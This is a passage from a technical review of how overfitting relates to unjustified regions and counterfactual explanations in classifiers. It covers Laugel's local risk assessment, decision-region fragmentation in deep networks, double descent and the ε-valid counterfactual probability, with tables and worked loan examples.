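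*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that searches for one path at a time instead of sampling a volume. It first tries the straight line between two inputs of the same predicted class. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm moves the midpoint to the nearest point it can find inside the class and repeats the process on each half. This works even for images with over 100,000 pixel values. A successful search is good evidence that the two inputs are connected, although the algorithm only checks the class at sampled points along the path. A failed search is weak evidence that they are not, because the algorithm may have missed a path. The method is therefore better at showing that a counterfactual is justified than at showing that it is not.

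### What the definition leaves out

The definition requires access to the training set. A bank could run LRA on its own model, but an applicant who can only submit inputs and read the decisions could not. The definition also requires numerical features, because there is no continuous path between unordered categories such as "employed" and "retired". Laugel restricted the experiments to numerical features for this reason. A program could code the categories as 0 and 1 and draw a line between them, but the points along it would be as meaningless as the race values of 0.3 that Wachter and colleagues obtained.

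Because the definition takes the training labels as correct, one wrong label can change both scores. Suppose the five-point dataset had a sixth example at (0.9, 0.9), mistakenly labelled red, and the three trees stayed the same. The example lies 0.41 from *x*, so the first shell would reach it and connect it to the corner. *R* would fall from 0.57 to 0 and *S* from 1 to 0, even though the only support for the classifier's prediction in the corner would be one wrong label. A model that memorises errors can therefore get a better score than one with no training examples in the same area. A correct label would change the scores in the same way, so LRA does not distinguish the two cases.

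A region can also be justified through a very narrow connection to a training example. Suppose the forest also predicted red in a vertical strip 0.001 wide at *x*₁ = 0.9, running through the blue band below the corner. The strip would link the corner to the red example at (0.8, 0.1), and every counterfactual in the corner would be justified. In the loan example, suppose the model approved everyone earning within £10 of £45,000, however long they had been in their job, and the bank had approved one such applicant with twenty years' service. The island of approvals around £45,000 would then be justified, but that one approval would give someone three months into a job little reason to trust the advice.

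LRA would probably miss the strip in the five-point example. Out of 10,000 samples in the shell, fewer than three on average would fall in the strip, far too few for a chain of steps of about 0.01 to cross a band 0.35 high. LRA would then report the corner as unjustified, although the definition counts it as justified. A far larger *n* would reverse this result. The sampled answer is arguably more useful here, but it depends on the sample size rather than on a stated minimum width for the strip.

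Connectedness and distance from the data are separate properties, and *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) measures both. It scores connectedness as 1 or 0. To measure whether a counterfactual is an outlier, it divides the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour of the same kind. In the five-point forest, the red point (0.1, 50) is justified because the left-hand red area extends upwards without limit, even though its outlier ratio is about 50. The edge of the unjustified corner nearest to *x* has a ratio of only 0.56, so the ratio alone would not show that the corner is unjustified.

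For some neural networks, the definition cannot identify any unjustified counterfactuals. *Topological properties of basins of attraction and expressiveness of width bounded neural networks* (2020) gives a new proof of a known result about "pyramidal" networks, whose layers never become wider from input to output. If the weight matrices have full rank and the activation function is continuous, increasing and can output any real number, the inputs assigned to each class form a single connected region. One correctly classified training example then justifies every counterfactual of its class, even an implausible one. The result does not cover the common ReLU activation, whose output is never negative.

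Experiments suggest that ordinary image classifiers behave similarly. Fawzi and colleagues tested CaffeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. Each pair contained a real photograph and, depending on the setting, another photograph with the same predicted class, a photograph of something else altered to receive that class, or random noise altered to receive it. Their algorithm always found a path between the two images that stayed within the class. This suggests that altered noise would usually pass a test of justification, although the experiment was not quite such a test because the photographs came from the validation set rather than the training set.

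Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) extended the method from paths to surfaces in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They joined four images with the same predicted class into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface of that class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops they tested on six ImageNet classifiers, including recent transformer models. Like an ε-chain, each surface was checked only at a finite resolution, about half a grey level per pixel, and could contain smaller gaps.

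Laugel trained a convolutional network to 99% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then altered 1,000 test images almost imperceptibly so that the network misclassified them. LRA was impractical with 784 pixels per image, so Laugel drew a straight line from each altered image to the nearest correctly classified training example of the wrongly predicted digit and checked 10,000 points along it. The predicted class stayed the same along all 1,000 lines, so every altered image was justified at that resolution, although a person would still have read it as the original digit.

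## Experiments that vary how closely the model fits

The main measurements of unjustified regions come from a paper and a thesis. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) compares several kinds of classifier and concludes that the choice of learning algorithm heavily affects the risk of unjustified explanations. Laugel's 2020 thesis gives detailed figures and also tests overfitting more directly, by changing one classifier setting at a time and running LRA on each version.

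### Tuned classifiers on six datasets

Laugel used two simple datasets, half-moons and wine measurements, and four larger ones, which cover housing in Boston, German loan applicants, the popularity of online news articles, and the risk that US defendants will reoffend. Laugel trained each classifier on 90% of the records and ran LRA on every record in the other 10%.

Five-fold cross-validation set the parameters of each classifier. For each candidate setting, this procedure trains a model on four fifths of the data, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. It then keeps the setting with the best average accuracy, which helps prevent overfitting.

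The table shows *S*, the share of test inputs with an unjustified region nearby. The figure in brackets is *R*, the average share of the nearby counterfactual space that is unjustified. XGBoost is a form of boosted trees. Naive Bayes is a simple probabilistic model that treats the features as independent within each class.

| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Gaussian-kernel SVM | Naive Bayes |
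|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.37 (0.07) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Boston Housing | 0.63 (0.16) | 0.62 (0.14) | 0.29 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.07) |
| German Credit | 0.93 (0.44) | 0.93 (0.45) | 0.76 (0.10) | 0.27 (0.06) |
| Recidivism | 0.81 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.21) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.36 (0.08) |

On German Credit, 93% of the applicants tested had an unjustified region nearby when the model was a random forest or XGBoost, compared with 27% for naive Bayes. Laugel warns that the 93% may all be near the same region. The support vector machine and the random forest had fairly similar values of *S*, the share of applicants with an unjustified region nearby (0.76 and 0.93). They differed more in *R*, the share of the nearby counterfactual space that unjustified regions take up, which for a typical applicant was 0.10 for the support vector machine and 0.44 for the forest. *R* also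 varied widely between applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.37 for the forest.

Across all six datasets, *S* averaged 0.63 for random forests, 0.54 for XGBoost, 0.39 for support vector machines and 0.29 for naive Bayes. Laugel suggests that ensembles are more vulnerable because they combine the decisions of many weak models. This is consistent with the way a vote can create an empty pocket.

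Laugel also writes that simple models with worse predictions seem to have fewer unjustified regions. The results on individual datasets give this limited support. Laugel measured predictive performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On Boston Housing, the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.97 and an *S* of 0.29, while naive Bayes had a lower AUC, 0.87, and a higher *S*, 0.44. The forest predicted about as well as the support vector machine, with an AUC of 0.96, but had more than twice its *S*.

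Some of these figures also appear in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, but they are probably the same measurements and should count only once. The paper's values of *S* for half-moons, Boston Housing and Recidivism are identical to those in the thesis, and its values of *R* are nearly so, although Laugel and colleagues describe a 70/30 split and a forest of 200 trees. Different splits would be very unlikely to produce the same figures.

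### Deeper trees and narrower kernels

Switching from a forest to naive Bayes changes the whole learning algorithm. To isolate the effect of overfitting, Laugel varied a single parameter within each of two algorithms, using Boston Housing. The forest's maximum tree depth was set to seven values from 3 to 15, then left unlimited. The support vector machine's γ was set to eight values from 0.03 to 1. Raising either parameter allows a closer fit, and *R* tended to rise as either increased.

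Laugel trained a forest of three trees on half-moons. Without a depth limit, the forest grew to a depth of 14, and LRA found a pocket near one input that contained no training example of its class, giving *S* = 1 and *R* = 0.13. With a depth limit of 10, this pocket merged with a neighbouring region that did contain such examples, and both scores fell to 0.

For this to happen, the forest only had to change its prediction in the gap between the two regions, and the pocket could keep its class. A counterfactual search could therefore return the same point from both forests, but the point would be justified in only one of them. The point is better advice under the second forest only if the new connection reflects a pattern in the data, which LRA does not test.

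*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* gives another small example, in which the closer fit came with worse predictions. Laugel and colleagues trained two support vector machines on two iris measurements. Test accuracy was 0.80 with scikit-learn's default parameters and 0.73 with the parameter *C* raised to 50. The model with the higher *C* had two small regions without any training examples, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals generated for it did not connect to a training example of their class. Laugel and colleagues describe the high *C* as strong regularisation, but in scikit-learn it means weak regularisation, so the result points in the same direction as the Boston experiments. The evidence is slight, because the test set was 30% of the 150 flowers and the fall in accuracy amounts to three flowers. Laugel and colleagues also don't report the share of unconnected counterfactuals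 for the default model.

A more basic weakness of the Boston experiments is that they use tree depth and γ as proxies for overfitting. Laugel does not report the gap between training and test performance at each setting, so it is unclear where overfitting began or whether *R* rose with it. Laugel acknowledges that random forests are not supposed to overfit, because each tree sees only some of the features, but explicitly assumes that deeper trees make the whole forest overfit more. A forest of fully grown trees often predicts new cases as well as a shallower one. If that was true here, the rise in *R* had little to do with overfitting in the usual sense. Plotting *R* alongside the test error would show whether the two rise together.

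Deeper trees can also divide the space into more cells. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves and a tree of depth 10 at most 1,024, so pockets are more likely to form in a forest of deeper trees, whether or not its predictions on new data get worse. Raising γ also has a separate effect, because the bias term then determines the prediction in more of the space. The experiments cannot separate these effects from overfitting.

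*R* can also change while the pockets stay the same. A model that fits more closely usually classifies more training examples correctly, so the example that sets the radius of LRA's ball may be nearer and the ball smaller. Laugel notes that a given unjustified region produces a higher *R* for an input close to the decision boundary, so some of the rise in *R* may come from smaller balls. But each additional correctly classified example can justify a region that had no support, which would lower *R*. Reporting *S* and the size of the ball at each setting would have helped to separate these effects.

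Boston Housing is also the only dataset on which Laugel varied both parameters. It has 506 records, so a 10% test set contains about 50, and several of those may be near the same pocket. The same settings may also give different results on other data. For example, when Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada grew forests without a depth limit, the average tree depth was 8.9 on a breast cancer dataset and 48.9 on Adult, a census dataset. A depth limit of 10 would hardly affect the first forest but would remove most of the second.

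### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No repetition of the LRA experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2019 work for the point that how a counterfactual should be read depends on the shape of the model's decision boundary.

The closest new experiments measure how easy it is to find a counterfactual, not whether the training data support it. *Generalizability through Explainability* (Giorgi and Silvestri, 2025) reports that the more a model overfits, the easier it is to find a counterfactual for a randomly chosen input. Giorgi and Silvestri also contributed to a more detailed study, *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025), so the two studies are not fully independent.

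Veglianti and colleagues drew 1,000 random points within a fixed distance of each training example and recorded the share that the model put in a different class from the example. This share depends on the margin, the distance from the example to the decision boundary. With two features and a straight boundary halfway between the example and the edge of the sampled disc, about 20% of the points lie beyond the boundary, and the share approaches 50% as the margin shrinks to zero.

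Researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data about drinking water. As training accuracy rose, the average margin fell and the share of nearby counterfactuals grew. They then trained larger networks on the same data and on air quality data, with and without dropout, a method that reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. The share grew in all the networks, but it was consistently higher in those without dropout.

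Veglianti and colleagues present the share as a measure of overfitting, but they plot it against training accuracy rather than the gap between training and test performance. Training accuracy also rises when a model learns real patterns. A model that gives every input the same class has no counterfactuals, so the share must increase once it learns to tell the classes apart. The dropout comparison is better evidence because it shows a difference between networks trained on the same data with and without this method of limiting overfitting.

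This result cannot replace a measurement of unjustified regions. Counterfactuals became easier to find as the logistic regression trained, even though its flat boundary would normally leave no unjustified regions. A closer boundary can make counterfactuals more common without making any of them unjustified.

### Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes

Nearest-neighbour classifiers provide the clearest evidence against a simple link between overfitting and unjustified regions. With one neighbour, *S* is always 0, however badly the classifier does on new cases. Laugel also tested a version in which cross-validation chose the number of neighbours, *k*. The table compares the two versions but omits the wine data, because the thesis prints the same AUC figures for it as for half-moons, apparently by mistake.

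| Dataset | AUC, one neighbour | AUC, tuned *k* | *S*, one neighbour | *S*, tuned *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Boston Housing | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Online news | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.73 |

On every dataset, the tuned classifier made better predictions and had more inputs near an unjustified region. On German Credit, the one-neighbour classifier was only slightly better than guessing on new applicants, despite classifying the training set perfectly. Tuning *k* improved its predictions and raised *S* from 0 to 0.92. This comparison is more informative than the experiments with tree depth and γ because it includes performance on new data. The size of the increase in *S* is less certain, because LRA becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. On half-moons,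 which has only two features, *S* rose to just 0.02.

Laugel also varied *k* from 1 to 10 on half-moons, training on 70% of the data. *R* was necessarily 0 for one neighbour and showed no clear downward trend as *k* increased. If overfitting caused the unjustified regions, *R* should have fallen as more neighbours smoothed out the predictions.

The naive Bayes results suggest that unjustified regions can also come from a model that fits too loosely. The usual version for numerical features fits a bell curve to each feature in each class, so it has few ways to follow individual training examples. Even so, naive Bayes had an *S* of 0.44 on Boston Housing.

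A loan model with income as its only feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank's records contain equal numbers of approved and refused applicants. Approved applicants have an average income of £50,000 with a standard deviation of £20,000, and refused applicants average £25,000 with a standard deviation of £5,000. The bell curve fitted to the approved incomes is wider, so it is the higher of the two at both extremes. The model therefore approves anyone earning more than about £34,200, but also anyone earning less than about £12,450. If the records contain no approvals below £30,000, they don't justify approving these lowest earners. The model does so because a bell curve describes the approved incomes poorly, and any records with the same averages and standard deviations would produce the same curves.

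Overfitting is therefore neither sufficient for unjustified regions, as the one-neighbour classifier shows, nor necessary for them, as the loan example shows. It may still raise the risk of them in some types of model. The Boston results are consistent with this for random forests and Gaussian-kernel machines, although a finer division of the input space could also explain the rise in *R*. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the usual remedy for overfitting can increase the risk, so a small gap between training and test performance does not guarantee that a model's counterfactuals have support in the data.

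## Decision regions in deep neural networks

Large neural networks often fit their training labels exactly and still classify new cases well. If a close fit always created artefact regions, these networks should contain many of them. Most experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They typically vary the network's size but keep the training data the same.

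### Double descent

As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, reproduced this curve with ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They varied its width parameter *k*, normally 64, and gave 20% of the training images a random wrong label. Test error on correctly labelled images reached a first low at *k* = 4, where the network was too small to reproduce the wrong labels, then peaked near *k* = 10 and fell again. The peak lies close to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network first fits essentially all its training labels. There was no such peak when all the labels were correct. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that a larger share of wrong labels makes the peak higher.

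A linear model that fits a wrong label can make large errors on other inputs, while one with more parameters can fit the same label and make only small errors. Suppose the right output is 0 everywhere, but the training set labels *x* = 1 correctly as 0 and *x* = 1.1 incorrectly as 1. The model *a* + *bx* has just enough parameters to fit both labels, and the only solution is *a* = −10 and *b* = 10, which gives an output of 10 at *x* = 2. Now add a feature *z* that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. The model *a* + *bx* + *cz* can fit both labels in infinitely many ways. The solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters has *a* ≈ −0.05, *b* ≈ 0.05 and *c* ≈ 0.995. It still reproduces the wrong label, but its output at *x* = 2 and *z* = 0 is only about 0.05.

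*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains double descent in similar terms. Near the threshold, the fitted model varies greatly from one training sample to another. Beyond it, extra parameters can reduce this variance if the training method favours well-behaved solutions among the many exact fits, but a larger model is not guaranteed to predict better. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive the curve rigorously for linear models and some closely related models, but deep networks are more complicated.

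If the peak comes from variance, averaging many networks should reduce it. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. For single networks, test error rose between two widths near the threshold. Averaging the predictions of 32 or more networks of each width removed the rise. Many of the extra errors must therefore have differed between networks, even though all were trained on the same data.

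Double descent gives no reason to expect that growing ever deeper trees would remove a forest's pockets. An influential experiment found a double-descent curve for trees, but *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) showed that the curve combined the effects of two separate changes. The experimenters had first added leaves to a single tree and then, once it was fully grown, added more trees. Switching from leaves to trees at a different point could move or remove the peak. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves never produced a second descent.

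### Mislabelled examples in large networks

Experiments by Somepalli and colleagues suggest that large networks predict well without confining each wrong label to a tiny region. They took 5,000 images and measured how far they could move from each one, in ten random directions, before the predicted class changed. The typical distance grew as the network's width parameter *k* increased from 10, even for the mislabelled images alone. In their plots, mislabelled images lay just inside the boundary at *k* = 10 but in the middle of their regions at *k* = 64.

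Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, reached a similar result with a different method. They altered each training image by increasing amounts, for example by shifting it or changing its colours, and measured how sharply the network's loss changed. The sharpness peaked near the interpolation threshold, most strongly around mislabelled images. Large networks fitted the same images smoothly, and they confidently predicted the wrong label over a large volume around each mislabelled one.

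Noise islands can therefore grow while test error falls. This is consistent with the theorem of Belkin and colleagues, in which memorised errors take up a vanishing share of the space as the training set grows, because these experiments kept the training set fixed. The distances that Somepalli and colleagues measured don't show that the margin grew, because a random direction usually misses the nearest part of the boundary. But if a wider network surrounds a mislabelled record with a larger island, a counterfactual search starting nearby may be more likely to end there.

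### Counting regions on a plane

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, far too many for Local Risk Assessment to cover with samples. Somepalli and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices instead. Three training images *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ define a plane, and every point on it has the form

*x*₁ + *s*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *t*(*x*₃ − *x*₁)

for some numbers *s* and *t*. Each point is itself an image, a blend of the three. They ran the network on a dense grid of points in a rectangle around the three images and counted the connected patches of a single predicted class. The average count over 1,000 such planes is the network's fragmentation.

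The planes pass through training images because slices far from the data have little structure. When Somepalli and colleagues used images of random pixels, one type of network, DenseNet, classified them all as birds. They also proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough with its input must give nearly the same output over most of the input space. These uniform areas resemble the regions far from the training data in a Gaussian-kernel machine, where a constant term decides the class.

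In networks trained with wrong labels, fragmentation rose to a sharp peak near *k* = 10 and was much lower by *k* = 20. Networks trained with correct labels had a smaller peak near *k* = 7. The wider networks reproduced almost all the wrong labels with fewer regions, so the extra regions at the peak were not needed to fit the data. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the peak in test error comes mainly from these unnecessary regions and not from the islands around mislabelled images.

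They also trained each network design several times from different random starting points and compared the resulting networks' predictions at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes. Agreement was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped near the threshold. This is good evidence that many of the extra regions are artefacts, since a region that appears in only one of two networks trained on the same data depends on how that network was fitted.

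Even accurate networks disagree to some extent. With a standard training method, ResNet-18 classified about 95% of test images correctly, but two copies agreed on only about 84% of the points on the planes. Most of these points are blends of photographs with no obviously correct class, so the disagreement barely affects test accuracy, but it would affect an explanation that relied on the network's output at such points.

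In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with smaller convolutional networks. They mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, drew 500 sets of three images from the same class, and classified 2,500 points on the plane through each set. Fragmentation again followed the test-error curve, peaking near the interpolation threshold and declining in larger networks. It was also higher when some training labels were wrong than when all were correct.

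These results distinguish interpolation from overfitting. A network near the interpolation threshold and a much wider one can both reproduce nearly every training label, yet the wider one has fewer decision regions on these planes and predicts better. Zero training error is therefore a poor guide to fragmentation, which the experiments link instead to poor performance on new data.

### Foreign regions and the generalisation gap

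Laugel did not report the gap between training and test performance in the experiments with tree depth and γ. Mouton and colleagues tested whether fragmentation predicts this gap on Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a benchmark of trained image classifiers. Each of its eight tasks has its own dataset and family of networks. The aim is to rank the networks in a task by their gap, using only the networks and their training data.

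Counting regions gives a tiny region the same weight as a large one, so Mouton and colleagues added two measures based on area. Foreign-region coverage is the share of the sampled plane taken up by regions that contain none of the three images. Foreign-class coverage is the share that the network assigns to a class other than that of the three images. For example, suppose three cat photographs define a plane sampled at 2,500 points. Of these, 1,800 lie in a cat region containing all three photographs, 200 lie in a separate cat region and 500 are classified as dogs. Foreign-region coverage is then 700/2,500, or 28%, and foreign-class coverage is 500/2,500, or 20%.

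The table gives the average benchmark scores. A higher score means that a measure adds more information about the gap beyond what the training settings provide, and zero means that it adds none. Constrained margin, an earlier measure from the same research group, is the distance to the decision boundary along the directions in which the data vary most.

| Measure | Four development tasks | Four test tasks |
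|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 15.9 | 17.0 |
| Foreign-region coverage | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| Foreign-class coverage | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| Constrained margin | 29.5 | 27.3 |

Fragmentation helps predict the gap, but the area of the foreign regions predicts it better. Mouton and colleagues also computed rank correlations, where 1 means that a measure orders the networks exactly by their gap and −1 means that it reverses the order. On the test tasks, the correlation averaged 0.54 for fragmentation and 0.66 for foreign-class coverage. The correlations varied widely between tasks. On one development task they were −0.23 and 0.02, so more fragmented networks there tended to have slightly smaller gaps.

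A foreign region can still be justified. The separate cat region in the example might contain many training photographs of cats outside the plane, and the dog region might be reasonable if the blends in it look like dogs. Neither measure checks whether a region connects to a correctly classified training example of its class.

### How fragmentation changes during training

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, followed networks for up to 4,000 passes over the training data. They describe three phases, in which a network first learns general patterns, then memorises atypical examples, and finally continues to change while fitting all the training data. They added no wrong labels for this comparison, so the atypical examples were mostly unusual pictures.

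In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, fragmentation grew while the network memorised the atypical examples and then levelled off, in one case after a slight fall. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers behaved similarly. But when Sharon and Dar trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fragmentation hardly changed. Memorising atypical examples may therefore fragment the input space in some networks, but not in all. The timing alone does not prove that memorisation is the cause, because other properties of the network change during the same phase.

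Mouton and colleagues found that fragmentation during training broadly followed the error on held-out images. Fragmentation was very low before training began, but this may only reflect that an untrained network can give almost every input the same class. The researchers also checked whether large weights explain fragmentation. The overall size of the weights changed smoothly as the networks grew, without a peak like the one in fragmentation, and the researchers consider the underlying cause unknown.

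### Exact plots and the claim that boundaries are nearly linear

Counting regions on a grid of 50 by 50 points can miss a region that falls between the points, or break a thin diagonal strip into several pieces. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids both errors by calculating the boundary on a plane exactly. The method works for networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged.

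On a plane, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into polygons. The first layer is linear inside each polygon, so the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines there and divide it further. Repeating this for every layer produces pieces on which the whole network is linear. In a two-class network, any decision boundary inside a piece is therefore a straight segment. Finding 1,000 pieces took about seven minutes for a network with 138 million parameters.

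Neighbouring linear pieces often have the same predicted class, so one decision region can contain several pieces. On one slice of the space of handwritten digits, Humayun and colleagues found 8,814 pieces for a convolutional network and 318 for a fully connected network with slightly more parameters. The convolutional network did not necessarily have more decision regions.

They also plotted the boundary of a network that distinguishes two breeds of cat at several points during training. The boundary moved abruptly between 100 and 150 passes over the data, and on one plane it left the plotted area altogether. It barely moved from 200 to 300 passes.

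Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, argues that well-trained deep networks do not have complex decision boundaries. Yao trained the image classifier VGG19 until it fitted all its CIFAR-10 training images, then examined how it separated cats from dogs. The network's last layer receives 512 features for each image, and Yao plotted the two combinations of these features that vary most. The boundary in this plot was irregular shortly before the end of training, when training accuracy was about 99.5%, but almost straight in the finished network.

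This result concerns the final features, where the boundary between two classes is flat by construction. The last layer gives each class a weighted sum of the 512 features, and the boundary lies where the two sums are equal. The irregularities in Yao's earlier plots must come from reducing 512 dimensions to two, because cats and dogs still overlapped in the plot. The straight line in the final plot shows that the network learned features that separate the training images well.

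A flat boundary in feature space can still correspond to several regions in input space. Suppose a model has one input *x*, computes the feature *x*², and predicts red when that feature exceeds 1. This single cut-off produces two red regions in the input space, one below −1 and one above 1. If every red training example has a positive *x*, the training data don't justify the region below −1.

The two accounts are therefore compatible. Mouton and colleagues found that fragmentation inside their networks decreased from layer to layer and was lowest in the last hidden layer. The input space matters more for counterfactuals, because people use them to decide which inputs to change.

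### What a slice can miss

Two regions that are separate on a plane may be parts of the same region in the full space. A flat cut through a ring doughnut, for example, can produce two separate discs. A plane can also miss a region entirely. Fragmentation therefore doesn't measure how many decision regions a network has, and it could change without any region in the full space splitting or merging.

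Swaminathan and Akgün provide evidence that such separations are often only apparent. They first tried to fill each of their 6,000 loops with a simple blend of its four corner images. This surface failed in 58% to 94% of cases, depending on the classifier, usually because it contained points of another class. They could always bend the surface around these interruptions by subdividing it and moving the offending points. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, the procedure correctly left the loop unfilled unless the hole was smaller than the procedure's resolution.

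Swaminathan and Akgün then compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The procedure filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to adjust the untrained networks to stop them from predicting one class almost everywhere. It still suggests that large, well-connected regions result partly from training.

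These experiments cannot rule out empty pockets. Swaminathan and Akgün started every loop from real images, so they could not have found a region that contains none. Patches of other classes interrupted their surfaces, but they did not examine whether those patches connect to training images. Somepalli and colleagues' planes cross areas without data, but they cannot show whether a region found there connects to data elsewhere. A direct test would start from a patch on a plane and search the full space for a path to a training image of the same class.

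Recent work has begun to measure decision boundaries without relying on a few flat slices. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) proposes the size of the boundary as a measure of a network's complexity. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature and its distance from images directly in the input space. Their results suggest that boundaries lie close to images in large, continuous sets of directions. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did, so two networks with the same accuracy may give quite different counterfactuals for the same image.

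## What overfitting does to counterfactual explanations

In the five-point example, an empty pocket reverses the advice that a counterfactual gives. The forest classifies *x* = (0.5, 0.8) as blue, and the closest counterfactual lies in the empty top-right corner, so the advice is to raise *x*₁ by just over 0.15. The nearest justified counterfactual lies in the area with the red example at (0.1, 0.8), and reaching it means lowering *x*₁ by just over 0.20. If red stood for approval and *x*₁ for the length of a loan, the applicant would learn that the bank would approve a longer loan, even though the only approved applicant with the same *x*₂ had a shorter one.

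An applicant who followed this advice would move away from the evidence for a red prediction. At (0.66, 0.8), the two closest training examples are blue, and the nearest red one is 0.56 away. Raising *x*₁ further does not help, because the corner contains no red examples. The red prediction there is also fragile, since adding two more trees identical to Tree C would turn the corner blue by three votes to two, and the forest would still classify all five training examples correctly. Lowering *x*₁ would give a red prediction with or without the extra trees.

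The pocket reduces the margin of *x* from 0.20 to 0.15 and lets the search end at a point that no training example supports. Research on overfitting and counterfactuals has mostly examined one of these effects at a time.

### The ε-valid counterfactual probability

Veglianti and colleagues define the ε-valid counterfactual probability, or ε-VCP, to measure how easy it is to find a counterfactual. Here ε is the radius of the neighbourhood they search, not the step length of an ε-chain. If an input has margin *m*, every point closer than *m* shares its class, so any counterfactual within ε must lie in the shell between the distances *m* and ε. The ε-VCP is the probability that a random point from this shell belongs to a different class.

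For a flat boundary and uniform sampling, Veglianti and colleagues derive an exact formula. With *d* features and *h* = *m*/ε, the probability is

*p* = ½ · *I*(1 − *h*²; (*d* + 1)/2, ½) / (1 − *h*^*d*),

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function with values between 0 and 1. The numerator is the share of the whole ball that lies beyond the boundary. The denominator is the share of the ball that belongs to the shell.

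With two features, the numerator becomes (arccos *h* − *h*√(1 − *h*²))/π. If the margin is half of ε, this is (1.047 − 0.433)/π, or about 0.20. Dividing by 1 − 0.25 gives an ε-VCP of about 0.26. In their experiments, Veglianti and colleagues estimate the share of the whole ball, which is the undivided value, about 0.20 in this example. If the margin is a tenth of ε, the ε-VCP is about 0.44.

The number of features matters as much as the margin. With ten features and a margin of half of ε, the ε-VCP is about 0.04, because most random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary. The nearest counterfactual is still as close as it was with two features. A search that follows the slope of the model's output can move directly towards it, whereas about 24 out of 25 random samples from the neighbourhood are not counterfactuals. The ε-VCP therefore measures how common counterfactuals are in a neighbourhood,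 not how far away the nearest one is or how hard it is to reach with a directed search.

Veglianti and colleagues approximate a curved boundary with a flat one that touches it at the point nearest to the input. This approximation is accurate only when ε is barely larger than the margin, so the theory is of little use for pockets, whose boundaries turn sharply. In the five-point example, *x* has a margin of 0.15. With ε = 0.4, the flat formula gives 0.31, but the true value is about 0.42 because there are red areas on both sides of *x*.

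The ε-VCP also does not use the positions of the training examples. Adding a correctly labelled red example to the empty corner would justify every counterfactual there, but the ε-VCP would still be 0.42 if the trees stayed the same. A high value can therefore occur whether all, some or none of the counterfactuals are justified.

### Whether overfitting shrinks the margin

A smaller margin makes counterfactuals more common, at least near a flat boundary. The ε-VCP can measure overfitting only if overfitting shrinks the margin, a claim Veglianti and colleagues support with experiments and earlier research.

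Veglianti and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout on water and air quality data had a lower ε-VCP. This is consistent with a link to overfitting, but they did not plot the ε-VCP against performance on new data.

To make their logistic regression overfit, they expanded the nine water measurements into 5,005 features by adding powers and products, then sampled random points in the expanded space. Almost none of those points corresponds to a possible water sample, because a random change might alter the acidity, for example, without making the matching change to its square. The growing ε-VCP therefore reflects a shrinking margin in a space where most counterfactuals could not exist. The boundary is flat only in this expanded space, and in terms of the original nine measurements it can curve and could enclose pockets.

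Giorgi and Silvestri trained a network with two hidden layers on the water data, without any protection against overfitting, and recorded the average distance from each training example to its counterfactual. The distance began to fall as the test loss began to rise. Rising test loss is a more direct sign of overfitting than high training accuracy, but the result comes from one network on one dataset, and the distance and the loss could both have changed with training time for unrelated reasons. They also calculated the distances from a straight-line approximation of the network at each example, which cannot detect a pocket.

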